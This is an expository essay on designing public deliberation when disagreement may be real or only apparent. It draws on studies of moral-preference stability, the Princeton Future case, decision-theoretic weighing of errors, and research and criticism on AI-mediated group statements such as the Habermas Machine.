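The biggest difficulty is that a changed answer is not always a mistake. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated six of the pairs over two weeks and up to ten sessions, with the patients in different positions on the screen. In the larger of their two studies, the 52 participants gave their usual answer more than 99 percent of the time on uncontroversial pairs. For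 three contested pairs they did so only 86 to 88 percent of the time, and just five participants never changed an answer.

People took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones, so haste does not explain the changes. They were also less consistent when their other choices suggested that they rated the two patients almost equally. Many of the changes therefore look like close calls. A correction that keeps only the usual answer would count someone who leans slightly towards closing the track as a firm opponent of the road. Gordon and colleagues accept this limitation and note that such a person might be content with either decision. An organiser who sees an answer change should ask how strongly the person holds it before counting them on either side.

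Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each session's answers to predict every possible choice between two patients. Models of the same person on different days made the same prediction for about 80 percent of choices, and models of different people did so for about 73 percent. The comparison is rough because the single-day models were fitted to less data, and even when a fixed rule generated the answers, agreement between days was only 89 percent. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on one session each when judging how much two people disagree.

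Careless answers can also leave a recognisable pattern. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) describes people labelling the tone of political texts in Setswana, a southern African language. They confused "negative" with "neutral" throughout, because Setswana speakers often criticise indirectly. In later batches, they confused every pair of labels, which the researchers attributed partly to people labelling mechanically. An organiser can check whether disagreement stays on particular questions, which suggests it is real, or spreads to all of them, which suggests fatigue.

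People's ratings can move closer together when they rate the same items again, even without discussion. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people re-scored 250 texts for subjectivity, and their new scores had a correlation of 0.678, much higher than the first time. The largest initial differences shrank most, as one would expect if some of them were due to chance.

Later methods try to identify where disagreement comes from as well as how much of it is noise. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) separate disagreement caused by unclear questions, lasting habits such as strictness, momentary slips, and stable differences in how people interpret an item. They tested their approach on data from four people who had judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained each answer. Two months later, the same four reviewed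 all the answers and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were. If someone rejects their own earlier answer, it was probably a slip, but if they stand by it and reject a colleague's, the disagreement is probably real.

Chew and colleagues found that errors clustered on ambiguous sentences when they compared answers with the consensus. When they instead compared each person's answers with that person's own later judgement, error rates barely differed between sentences and depended mainly on who had answered. The study involved only four people judging logic, so it can't show how residents would judge a road, but an organiser can use the same procedure and have people review anonymous reasons, including their own.

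*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses information about people's backgrounds to remove noisy answers while keeping consistent differences between groups. On artificial data, it recovered the true answers better than traditional methods that combine everyone's answers into one. But the organiser has to know which groups matter. If the real division over the track is between people who own a four-wheel drive and people who don't, sorting them by age may make that disagreement look like noise.

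### Disagreement between ideal judges

After all these checks, two Bloomfield Track jurors may still rank the forest and access to a doctor differently. Philosophers have asked when such a disagreement is fundamental, meaning that no mistake on either side explains it.

In the 1950s, Richard Brandt looked for moral disagreements between people who held the same factual beliefs about an action. He studied the Hopi of Arizona, whose children sometimes caught birds and played with them so roughly that the birds died. Hopi adults did not object, though Brandt thought many other Americans would. He looked for a belief that might explain the difference, such as a belief that birds feel no pain or are rewarded after death, and found none. He concluded that the two groups probably differed in their basic values.

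John Doris and Alexandra Plakias extended the test in a 2008 essay. They ask whether ignorance of the facts, partiality (including self-interest) or faulty reasoning can explain away a disagreement. If none of them can, the disagreement is probably fundamental. One of their cases comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who sent American employers letters from an invented job applicant. The applicant admitted killing a man who had boasted of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. Employers in the South and West responded more sympathetically than those in the North. When the applicant had stolen cars instead, the regions did not differ. Doris and Plakias saw no obvious mistake of fact or logic behind the regional difference over violence and honour.

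Nobody has ever observed two fully informed, impartial people who reason perfectly, so however many mistakes a researcher rules out, a critic can suggest another that might explain the disagreement. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams also questioned whether Brandt could know that the Hopi understood the children's game as he did. If they didn't, the two sides may not have been judging the same thing. Deciding what counts as a mistake also involves moral judgement. For example, a resident who puts their own village first may look partial to a visitor and properly loyal to a neighbour.

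Barring disputed words can't always show whether a disagreement is real. Chalmers imagines two philosophers who disagree about which acts are right, one judging by duties and the other by consequences. If a facilitator bars "right", they will talk about what people "ought" to do, and if the facilitator bars every moral word, they will have no way to state their disagreement. That would usually suggest that a dispute is only about words, but Chalmers thinks these two may have a real disagreement that they can't put in simpler terms.

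An organiser can still use a weaker version of the test by correcting one possible mistake at a time and seeing whether anyone changes their mind. If the jurors still disagree after hearing the ecologist, explaining each other's position accurately and considering how they would judge the case from the other's village, their disagreement is not necessarily fundamental, but it would be unwise to plan a process that depends on it going away.

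### Interviewing the parties before convening

Mediators do much of this work in a conflict assessment, a round of interviews held before anyone decides to call a meeting. Lawrence Susskind and Jennifer Thomas-Larmer set out the procedure in *The Consensus Building Handbook* (1999). A neutral assessor starts with the people most obviously involved, such as officials, residents and businesses, and asks each of them who else should be heard. The interviews are confidential, which makes it easier for people to explain the interests behind their public demands.

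The assessor then maps which groups care about which issues, what each group needs, and where they agree or conflict. The people interviewed read a draft and correct it. The final report recommends whether to go ahead with the process and, if so, who should take part, what they should discuss and how long it should take.

Some assessments should end with advice not to try for consensus. An essential group may refuse to take part, or may expect to do better in court. There may be too little time or money, or one side may be so powerful that it has no reason to compromise. Disputes over basic rights may belong in court, where a ruling can bind everyone. An assessor who hopes to run the process has a reason to recommend it.

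Buchs and colleagues propose a similar step for conservation projects, in which the organiser maps people's values through interviews, questionnaires or workshops. If everyone shares values, the organiser can concentrate on how to apply them. If not, they have to find out whether people could agree on a more abstract value and, failing that, whether anyone would make concessions.

They applied this framework to the Trézence Valley in France, where the local administration owned almost all of a 1,000-hectare site and wanted a conservation plan. Environmental groups cared most about rare species, the water agency about the services the river provides, and farmers' representatives about income from crops. In workshops during 2017 and 2018, the farmers persuaded the others that farming was part of the valley's lasting identity, and the group planned the site around that idea.

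In the Swiss canton of Fribourg, the administration and an association of municipalities fought over a water law for ten years. The administration wanted to manage whole river basins, and the municipalities wanted to keep their independence. Nobody mapped the two sides' values or had them deliberate, so nobody found out whether they could have agreed on something more abstract.

Two cases are too few to show that mapping made the difference. One member of the research team consulted on the Trézence plan, and the team concedes that hidden power relations may have influenced the discussions there. A facilitator should also bar words like "identity", since farmers and naturalists might want very different things from a valley that keeps its identity. Buchs and colleagues expect people to disagree again when they apply such a shared value.

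The Trézence map showed that the groups started from different values, but it could not show that they would find one in common. Buchs and colleagues say an organiser can learn that only by starting the deliberation.

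## Choosing a model and revising the choice as the process runs

An organiser has to choose a design before knowing how much of the disagreement is real. They might seek consensus among people who really disagree (a missed conflict) or plan for lasting conflict among people who could have agreed (a missed agreement). A conflict assessment makes both mistakes less likely but can't rule them out.

### Weighing the two errors

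Suppose the council deciding on the Bloomfield Track rates the harm of a missed conflict at 6, a missed agreement at 2 and a right choice at 0, on any scale that lets it compare them. Let p be the probability that the disagreement is only apparent. The expected harm is 6(1 − p) if the council seeks consensus, which is the wrong choice when the disagreement is real, and 2p if it plans for conflict, which is the wrong choice when the disagreement is only apparent. Seeking consensus therefore has the lower expected harm when 6(1 − p) is less than 2p, or when p is above 0.75.

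| Chance that the disagreement is apparent | Expected cost of seeking consensus | Expected cost of planning for conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

A council that thinks agreement is 60 percent likely should therefore still plan for conflict. The threshold for seeking consensus is the harm from missing a conflict divided by the sum of the harms from the two mistakes. If the two harms were swapped, the council should seek consensus whenever p was above 0.25. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but an organiser who does the calculation has to decide which mistake would be worse.

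A missed conflict does more harm when the decision is hard to reverse, as it is once a road has been paved. The same is true when some participants have power over others, because the weaker ones may keep quiet about their objections and end up worse off. Mansbridge adds that decisions last longer when the people who make them understand their own interests well. An agreement that hides a conflict may break down after the council has spent the money.

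Failing to reach a possible agreement does more harm when people have to go on cooperating. Mansbridge points to goods that everyone enjoys whether or not they contribute, such as clean air or clean dishes in a shared kitchen. Groups provide many of these with few resources because members feel a duty to help or care about one another, and deliberation can strengthen those motives. If volunteers repaired the track, a meeting that set them against each other could leave the council without a maintenance crew.

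The council also needs a rough estimate of p. James Fishkin wrote in Cato Unbound's *Dissensus on Consensus* (2009) that participants in his Deliberative Polls sometimes agree more after discussion and sometimes less. That doesn't give the council a figure, but it is a reason not to assume that p is above 0.75. The polls don't depend on either outcome, because their confidential questionnaires reduce the pressure to conform. However, the questionnaires only record a conflict and don't help anyone settle it.

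### Solving problems and making predictions

The value of consensus also depends on the group's task. *The Epistemic Value of Democratic Deliberation* (Estlund and Landemore, 2018) summarises this argument, which the political theorist Hélène Landemore and the social scientist Scott Page developed. Consensus can be the goal participants pursue, the rule for when they stop, or the outcome an ideal discussion would produce. Someone can reject consensus in one of these roles and accept it in another. For instance, a facilitator might hope for agreement but ask participants only to look for the best answer, so that nobody feels pressed to give in.

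In problem solving, the group searches for an answer that its members can recognise as good when they see it. Estlund and Landemore use the film *12 Angry Men*, in which a jury considers a murder charge. One juror produces a cheap copy of the murder weapon, a switchblade that was supposed to be unusual. Another, who grew up in a violent slum, explains how people really use such a knife. The jurors also work out from marks on an eyewitness's nose that she usually wears glasses. They drop one bad argument after another and end up unanimous. Here, consensus is a sign that nobody knows or can construct a better answer.

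Prediction is different, because several models of the future may be equally reasonable. Suppose one forecaster expects a gravel surface to bring 40 extra vehicles a day to the track and another expects 80. If the true figure is 65, their average of 60 is off by only 5. If the second forecaster had accepted 40 for the sake of agreement, the joint forecast would have been off by 25. Averaging works less well when both forecasters err in the same direction, but settling on one number too early still loses information. Landemore and Page call this kind of useful disagreement "positive dissensus".

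The case for diverse groups of problem solvers rests partly on Hong and Page's theorem that, under certain conditions, a random selection of problem solvers does better than a group of the best individual solvers. The best solvers may think alike and get stuck at the same point, while a more varied group includes someone who can see the next step. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, argues that the theorem has serious flaws, that Landemore misapplies it to politics, and that ability is indispensable.

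Even if the theorem is sound, it concerns people who think differently about a shared goal. Estlund and Landemore say that differences in fundamental values would harm the group's effort. The council should therefore sort its questions before choosing how to discuss them. It can ask a group to agree on the best way to stop erosion on the steep slopes, and collect separate forecasts of tourist traffic. The question of how much the forest matters compared with access to a doctor fits neither category, so the council still has to weigh missing a conflict against missing an agreement there.

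### Princeton Future

*Disagreement and Consensus* (Karpowitz and Mansbridge, 2005) describes a conflict that was missed in Princeton, New Jersey. At the time, the borough, which contained the downtown, and the more suburban township around it had separate governments but shared a library. When the library board decided to build a larger library downtown, the borough promised "adequate, affordable, and accessible" parking to the township, which paid the larger share of the library's taxes. The borough council and the library board eventually took this to mean at least 85 spaces, priced no higher than street meters.

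Some prominent residents, including a former university president, thought the town's adversarial politics would produce a poor plan for the area. They founded a citizens' group, Princeton Future, and raised nearly a quarter of a million dollars in a few months. From November 2000, trained coordinators led 34 small group discussions in homes and churches. They asked residents what they liked about Princeton and what they wanted to improve, and carefully recorded the answers. Black facilitators led four special meetings in a historically African American neighbourhood.

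Consultants turned the comments into a plan with a large public square, new walkways, a food market, a few apartments, and a garage with a large underground level and at most three levels above ground. In July 2001, after further public meetings, the borough council voted four to two to adopt the plan as a general guideline.

Many residents did seem to want the square, the market and the walkways, so Princeton Future had found some real agreement. But people who are asked only what they would like don't have to say what they would give up to get it. Karpowitz and Mansbridge found conflicts over parking and taxes that the discussions had left alone:

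| Group | What it wanted |
|---|---|
| Township residents | More downtown parking, because they had to drive to the library |
| Some borough residents, especially near the site | No increase in traffic |
| Borough council | The promised parking, at little cost to borough taxpayers |
| Downtown merchants | More street parking, and no loss of existing spaces during construction |
| Developer | A profit |

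Some residents also suspected the university of wanting the town to pay for its visitors' parking. The facilitators never had people who wanted more parking negotiate with people who opposed higher taxes. Consultants and Princeton Future's steering committee made the hard choices later, often in private. The council's vote was an early warning, because one of the two members who opposed the plan wanted more traffic analysis and the other wanted a different parking solution.

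In June 2002, the developer presented a proposal with a much smaller square, a much larger garage and many more apartments. Groundwater close to the surface had made underground parking extremely expensive. Princeton Future objected, won small changes, and then supported the proposal. At a packed council meeting that August, one of its leaders said, "There is community consensus."

Opponents organised petitions, founded groups and picketed the borough hall. About 62 percent of the letters a local newspaper published between June and December 2002 expressed some opposition, although its editors favoured the development. At public hearings that ran until January 2003, speakers demanded a referendum and said Princeton Future had ignored them. The council approved the proposal five to one. One member who had switched to supporting it said he expected it to lose a referendum overwhelmingly, but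 that most citizens hadn't taken the time to understand it.

Karpowitz and Princeton's Survey Research Center later surveyed registered voters. Just over half of those who had heard of Princeton Future's recommendations disagreed with them. People who had attended its meetings were almost evenly divided, with 49 percent agreeing and 48 percent disagreeing. Among people who hadn't attended, 27 percent agreed and 57 percent disagreed.

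These figures contradict the claim of a community consensus, but they don't show what people thought during the 34 discussions. The survey ran from August to November 2003, after the council's final vote, and fewer than half of the recipients replied. Some respondents may have been judging the developer's larger garage, because Princeton Future had also supported it. It is also unclear whether the meetings persuaded people or mainly attracted those who already liked the idea.

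### Hearings without negotiation

The hearings made the conflict public, but nobody used them to negotiate. Residents took turns at a microphone to explain how the development would affect them as neighbours, library users or business owners. Council members rarely looked for agreement among these positions and mostly replied with their own reasons for or against the proposal. Opponents became more emotional because they believed, correctly, that the council had already made up its mind.

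An organiser who plans for conflict also needs a way to deal with it. Mansbridge gives the example of a married couple who must choose between jobs in two cities. If they can talk only about what is good for "the marriage", neither can say that one of them will lose by the move. Once they admit this, they can work out how to compensate that person. Negotiators in Princeton might have looked for a similar trade, such as traffic controls on nearby streets in return for the extra parking spaces, though the residents might have refused it.

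Open conflict also keeps some people away. In the Vermont town Mansbridge studied, a young farmer dreaded town meetings because he came home with "a splitting headache", and another man stopped going because he feared for his heart. A council that opens with a confrontation may hear only from people who don't mind an argument. It may also miss a solution that would have suited everyone, because participants who expect a fight have less reason to look for such a solution.

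### Dynamic updating

Karpowitz and Mansbridge's remedy is dynamic updating, in which the group keeps revising its understanding of which interests its members share and which conflict. Interests can change during a discussion as people learn new facts, find allies or come to care about one another's problems. The facilitator therefore has to look for both conflict and agreement throughout, without pushing the group towards either. Karpowitz and Mansbridge describe this as a principle, which a facilitator could put into practice as follows:

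1. Before the first meeting, list the main decisions and who would gain or lose from each.
2. Tell participants that they may agree on some issues and remain opposed on others.
3. Ask about costs as well as hopes. In Princeton, that would have meant asking who should pay for the 85 parking spaces and which streets should take the traffic.
4. At fixed points, ask everyone what they now want and what they could not accept. Collect some answers in private, because people may be afraid to object in front of neighbours or employers.
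5. Revise the list. Draft joint recommendations where people agree, arrange negotiations where their interests conflict, and send whatever they can't settle to a vote or to elected representatives.
6. Repeat the questions when circumstances change, for example when a developer enlarges the garage.

The National Issues Forums, an American programme of public discussions, teach a similar approach. Their moderators present participants with hard choices and look for actions that most people could accept, without assuming everyone wants the same thing.

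For the fifth step, a facilitator could use the framework that Buchs and colleagues applied to the Trézence Valley. Its six categories run from harmony, where people share values and agree on how to apply them, to a locked-in dispute that nobody can resolve. One project can fall into several categories at once. Many Princeton residents were close to harmony about the square but deeply divided about parking, so a single model for the whole plan would not have suited both issues.

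The earlier calculation can also help decide when a check is worth making. Suppose the council puts the chance that the disagreement is apparent at 0.8 and seeks consensus, at an expected loss of 1.2. Halfway through, it privately asks whether anyone finds the draft unacceptable. Suppose people raise serious objections in 70 percent of real conflicts and 20 percent of apparent ones. If people object, the chance that the disagreement is apparent falls to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.14), or about 0.53, and the council should switch to planning for conflict. If no one does, the chance rises to about 0.91 and the council should continue seeking consensus. The check reduces the expected loss from 1.2 to 0.68, not counting any loss from the check itself.

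This assumes that the council can still change course easily. By August 2002, Princeton Future had backed the developer and publicly announced a consensus, so changing course would have been embarrassing. A facilitator should ask the awkward questions before anyone's reputation depends on the answers.

Karpowitz and Mansbridge do not settle how far a group can negotiate over conflicting interests without neglecting the common good. Mansbridge has some indirect evidence that bargaining need not destroy goodwill. The political theorist Jon Elster found that members of constitutional assemblies bargained more behind closed doors than in public. A team led by the political scientist Jürg Steiner analysed legislative debates in four countries and found that legislators also expressed more respect for other people's claims in closed sessions. Privacy may explain both the bargaining and the respect,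 though, and private decisions were part of what people in Princeton resented.

### What one town can show

Karpowitz and Mansbridge could not compare Princeton with a similar town that had no Princeton Future, and they concede that residents might have been just as angry without it. They argue that Princeton Future did at least damage deliberation's reputation, because many opponents blamed the process and called for a referendum instead.

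They also treat Princeton as close to an ideal test, since most of its adults had college degrees. They reason that if deliberation ran into trouble among such articulate people, it would face worse trouble elsewhere. That doesn't necessarily follow, because well-educated residents may also be unusually good at organising petitions and filling a council chamber. A poorer town might have had the same conflict with less visible opposition.

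A defender of consensus building could reply that Princeton Future did it badly. Innes explains in *Consensus building* that the practice grew out of mediation and bargaining over interests. A mediator from that tradition would have asked about parking and taxes early on. Princeton Future itself moved in this direction when the local arts council wanted to expand into a historically black neighbourhood. It arranged small negotiating sessions between the arts council and residents, moderated by Nicholas Katzenbach, a former US attorney general. Karpowitz and Mansbridge approve of the change but don't report how the talks ended.

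The reply is a good one for the Princeton case, but *Participation Beyond Consensus?* describes the same pressure against disagreement in established formats for assessing technology, so better technique may reduce the risk without removing it.

Cases like Princeton may also give organisers a biased view of the two errors. People who feel ignored write letters and picket the borough hall, so researchers can find a missed conflict and study it. A missed agreement is harder to find because people don't protest about an agreement no one thought to look for. An organiser who judges the harm of each error from well-known failures is therefore likely to underestimate the harm of missing an agreement.

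## Drafting a statement the whole group can accept

An organiser who seeks consensus needs a written statement. When everyone revises a draft in the same room, as in MIT's procedure, some people may be afraid to object. Caucus mediation avoids this problem by having the mediator meet each participant privately, then write a proposal that all of them might accept. A shop assistant who works for the tour operator can then tell the mediator that she wants fewer tour buses on the Bloomfield Track.

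The method has drawbacks. Participants rely on the mediator to pass on what the others think, and they can't question one another. It is also slow, because the mediator has to talk to everyone again after each new draft.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues used an AI system as the mediator. Their Habermas Machine collects members' opinions privately and writes a group statement, a text that expresses a position all members can endorse.

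### From private opinions to a group statement

In the experiments, groups of about five people discussed three questions in an hour, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question went through the same steps:

1. Each person spends five minutes writing an opinion in private. The average length is 65 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
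3. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, going by what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 so that it has several winners to show the group.
5. The participants rate and rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of that statement. The system drafts again, using the opinions, the statement and the critiques, and the participants rank the new versions.
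7. Everyone chooses between the first winning statement and the revised one.

The second model learned from earlier participants' rankings. It scores each statement for each person, and a standard formula called the Bradley–Terry model turns two scores into a probability. If the statements score r₁ and r₂, the chance that the person prefers the first is e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores to fit the choices people made.

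*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the machine infers people's preferences at this stage instead of asking for them. This spares participants from ranking 16 long paragraphs, but a bad prediction can eliminate a statement before anyone has seen it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a later essay by Tessler, Bakker and other members of the team, warns that predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. A resident who writes awkwardly could lose influence without knowing it. The essay suggests showing participants their predicted rankings so they can correct any errors.

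### How the simulated election picks a winner

Suppose the machine has written three statements about the Bloomfield Track. "Close" would close it, "Limit" would keep it open with a limit on tourist vehicles, and "Gravel" would cover it with gravel for everyone's use. The second model predicts these rankings:

| Members | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Close | Limit | Gravel |
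| 3 and 4 | Gravel | Limit | Close |
| 5 | Limit | Close | Gravel |

The system uses a voting rule called the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. Members 3, 4 and 5 prefer Limit to Close, and members 1, 2 and 5 prefer Limit to Gravel. Limit wins both contests by three to two, so it becomes the group statement, although only one person ranked it first.

Sometimes no statement beats all the others. In a group of seven, three people might rank the statements Close, Limit, Gravel; two might rank them Limit, Gravel, Close; and two might rank them Gravel, Close, Limit, perhaps because they want a proper road or none. Close then beats Limit five to two, Limit beats Gravel five to two, and Gravel beats Close four to three.

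The Schulze method then compares chains of wins and rates each chain by its narrowest win. Close beats Limit and Limit beats Gravel, each with five votes, so the chain from Close to Gravel has a strength of five. Gravel beats Close directly, but with only four votes. The only chain from Limit to Close includes that four-vote win, so it is weaker than Close's five-vote win over Limit. Close is therefore the winner.

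The method also works when some of the statements are nearly identical, as a language model can easily produce. Suppose three of five people want a vehicle limit and two want closure, but the model has worded the limit in three slightly different ways. If each of the three prefers a different wording, closure wins a count of first choices with two votes, against one for each version of the limit. When the statements are compared in pairs, every version of the limit beats closure by three to two, so one of them wins.

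Rankings leave out how strongly people feel. In the first example, the result would be the same whether members 1 and 2 found Limit almost as good as Close or found any tourist traffic intolerable. A 2022 predecessor of the machine used predicted strength of agreement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* explains that this has drawbacks, because strength of feeling is hard to compare between people and they could gain influence by exaggerating. An organiser who uses rankings should therefore also ask people whether they can accept the winner.

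### What happened in the experiments

Tessler and colleagues tested the system with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. Both of its models were versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. Newer models have surpassed Chinchilla and would probably write better drafts, so the figures are a poor guide to how well AI can now do this job. They are more useful as evidence about the process.

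To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and chose one member of each at random to mediate. The mediators received some training and could earn a bonus for statements their group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging about 126 words against 105, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no clear difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

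This result is weak evidence about how professional mediators would perform. The humans were ordinary participants doing an unfamiliar job. This experiment also left out the critiques, and much of a mediator's work is revising a draft after objections.

In the main experiments, which included critiques, people preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 percent of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it. To test this, the researchers asked new groups to compare revised drafts from two versions of the machine, only one of which was given their critiques. The groups ranked that version's drafts higher.

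Participants also rated their own position on each question before and after the process. The researchers measured a group's agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. On average, agreement rose by about eight points, which is equivalent to one in every five five-person groups moving from a 3–2 split to a 4–1 split while the rest stay the same. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent.

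In 75 further groups, participants read and rated one another's opinions without seeing any group statement, and their agreement did not change. So the convergence probably came from more than learning what the others thought. But these participants couldn't reply to one another either, so the experiment does not show that the machine works better than a conversation.

The benefit may not depend on AI. Groups converged similarly in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement. A council might get some of the same effect without software by having a good writer collect opinions privately and draft a text.

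### Majorities and minorities

A statement could please most of the group by ignoring everyone else. To check, Tessler and colleagues used a program that turns text into numbers to place every opinion and group statement on a line from disagreement to agreement with the proposal under discussion. They then estimated how much weight each statement gave to the minority. If the majority's opinions are at 1 and the minority's are at 0, a statement at 0.71 gives the minority a weight of 0.29.

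On average, minorities made up 29 percent of their groups, and the first statements gave them a weight of 0.29. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, so the minority's objections seem to have changed the text. But the measure is rough, since the position of people's written opinions on the line correlated only 0.64 with their own ratings. It also shows only which way a statement leans, so a text could give the minority its full weight and still leave out the reason its members cared about most.

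While the statements moved towards the minority, people's own positions moved on balance towards the majority. The majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds, and the minority in 20 to 26 percent. Minority members may have found the majority's position easier to accept once the text answered their objection, or they may have given in to pressure when they saw that they were outnumbered. Groups that saw more statements leaning towards the majority did not move further in that direction, which is some evidence against pressure. It doesn't rule pressure out, because people may need to see only one statement to realize that they are in the minority.

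The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. The participants met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and considered nine questions, without hearing from experts. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. The evidence of shifts on three other questions, including one about the minimum wage, was weaker.

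Positions on Brexit did not change. Seven years after the referendum, most participants had probably heard the main arguments many times, so a fifteen-minute exercise was unlikely to add much.

### What people mean when they endorse a statement

Tessler and colleagues accept that people may endorse a statement without fully sharing its view. Some may simply see it as the outcome of a fair process, reflecting what the researchers call a "settled disagreement". Consider two statements that a group might endorse about the Bloomfield Track:

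- We believe the track should stay open, with fewer tourist vehicles.
- We agree that the community needs to be able to reach a doctor. We disagree about whether that justifies keeping the track open to tourists.

Everyone could endorse the second statement without changing their mind. Endorsement of the first is harder to interpret. One person may endorse it because they think it is right, another because they expect something worse otherwise, and a third because it is well written and mentions their concern.

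The participants' survey answers suggest that something like this happened. In 60.3 percent of rounds, people said their view had not changed, yet in 66.6 percent, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original paragraph did. So in some rounds, people must have preferred the group's text without thinking that their view had changed. They may have found that it put their position more clearly than they had managed in five minutes, or they may have liked its balance.

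A winning statement can also hide how divided a group still is. Even in the set of groups where unanimity rose to 38.6 percent, more than 60 percent ended with at least one person who did not share the others' side of the question, yet each of these groups had a winning statement. A council that received only the statements could mistake them for agreement on policy. This would be a false consensus, a reported agreement that hides participants' remaining disagreement.

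The researchers asked people whether they personally agreed with the statement, which doesn't show whether they thought it fair to everyone. An organiser could ask separately whether the statement describes the group accurately, whether the person agrees with it, and whether they could live with a policy based on it. If all the residents say the statement is accurate but half say they don't agree with it, the council has a good description of their disagreement.

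### The critics

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine's design prevents the process from ending without agreement. Participants can't conclude that their positions are irreconcilable, because the process is complete only when it has produced a statement.

The voting rule returns a winner even if everyone dislikes all the candidates. An organiser could instead require, for example, that at least four of five members find the winner acceptable, and otherwise report that the group did not agree. The ballot could also include a standard candidate stating that the group remains divided. Neither change would require a new kind of AI system, but someone would have to test whether the second model can predict when people would prefer to report a disagreement.

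A more basic objection is that participants never argue with one another. They write twice and judge the machine's writing twice. For Palomo Hernández, this leaves out what makes deliberation valuable, which is that people have to justify their views to others and may reconsider what they ought to want. Some participants in the experiments did change their positions, so the process did more than add up fixed preferences. But they were responding to a text, and could not ask its author what a sentence meant or why another person cared about it.

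Palomo Hernández also thinks the machine's name misrepresents Habermas. Habermas asks people to be open to agreement, but in a 2022 article he calls consensus "unattainable" and treats every decision as open to challenge. This criticism of the name is fair, but it has no bearing on the quality of the statements. The further charge that the machine follows a utilitarian logic by maximising the group's total satisfaction is based on the 2022 predecessor and does not fit the later version's voting rule.

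A language model generated the discussion questions from examples that the researchers had written, and the researchers removed any that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández objects that choosing what people may discuss is a political decision, but concedes that a group could use the machine on its own questions.

Other critics have doubts about the kind of agreement the machine produces. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions its moral inclusiveness and the idea of rationality it assumes. Henrik Skaug Sætra, a researcher in the ethics of technology, writes in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that the experiments did not measure whether participants came to trust, respect or understand one another. The machine might have found a compromise in words without easing the tension between people. Sætra also worries that people who see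 AI as neutral will examine its statements less critically.

Flechtner (2026) argues in *The Deliberative Deficit* that the experiments can't show whether high rankings came from people reasoning their way to common ground or from the machine finding wording vague or agreeable enough for everyone. Flechtner proposes checking whether people who weigh the considerations similarly also come to rank the policies similarly. A group could do well on that test and remain divided, as long as its members' preferences followed from their reasons.

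*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* addresses several of these concerns. It concedes that private mediation may do little to build trust or empathy, and leaves open how much this matters. A group writing a document may need trust and empathy less than one recovering from a conflict. The essay reports that participants mostly felt they had influenced the outcome, almost never felt unwanted pressure, and often said they had learned about other viewpoints. This partly answers Sætra, though participants can learn about a view without coming to respect the people who hold it.

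The essay says that a mediator of this kind could also write statements of the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which would help people plan a vote or a negotiation. The 2024 experiments did not aim to produce such statements. The system learned to write texts that people would endorse, and nobody yet knows how often it would name a disagreement when leaving it out might win more support.

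### Larger groups and absent participants

In the 2024 experiments, at most five people in each group received the machine's drafts, but a town may have thousands of residents. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests working in stages. A thousand residents could form 100 virtual tables of ten, each with its own statement. The machine would then look for common ground among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting statements. Residents could inspect the text at every stage to see where their concern had dropped out. The essay acknowledges that seeking endorsement from very large groups might produce short, bland statements.

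*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this problem on a public platform where AI agents take part on behalf of absent users. Each agent interviews its user, then writes opinions and ranks statements for them, and the Schulze method picks the winner. The researchers compared ten ways of producing a statement across ten deliberations, with two language models as judges. Both judges rated the platform's own method best at representing users, but gave its statements only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how ready they were to put into practice. Statements from a language model simply told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but both judges rated them as less representative. The two judges' ratings differed widely on how much less, and no human rated the statements, so the size of this trade-off is uncertain.

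Agents can also make a group look more united than it is. Opinions that agents wrote from their memory of their users were more alike than those they wrote after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Users could correct their agents, but only 8 of the 91 who submitted an opinion through one of the platform's own agents revised one.

People may also adopt a machine's wording. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), groups of people and AI agents played a game in which they tried to converge on a description. When one member in eight was an agent, the final descriptions were 8 percent more alike than in all-human groups, and the agents had mostly adapted to the people. When agents made up a large share of the group, the people adapted to them. Groups with few agents and groups with many reached similar levels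 of agreement, so an observer could not tell from that level alone who had adapted to whom. The game did not involve values, but the result is a reason for organisers to compare the final statement with the participants' original words.

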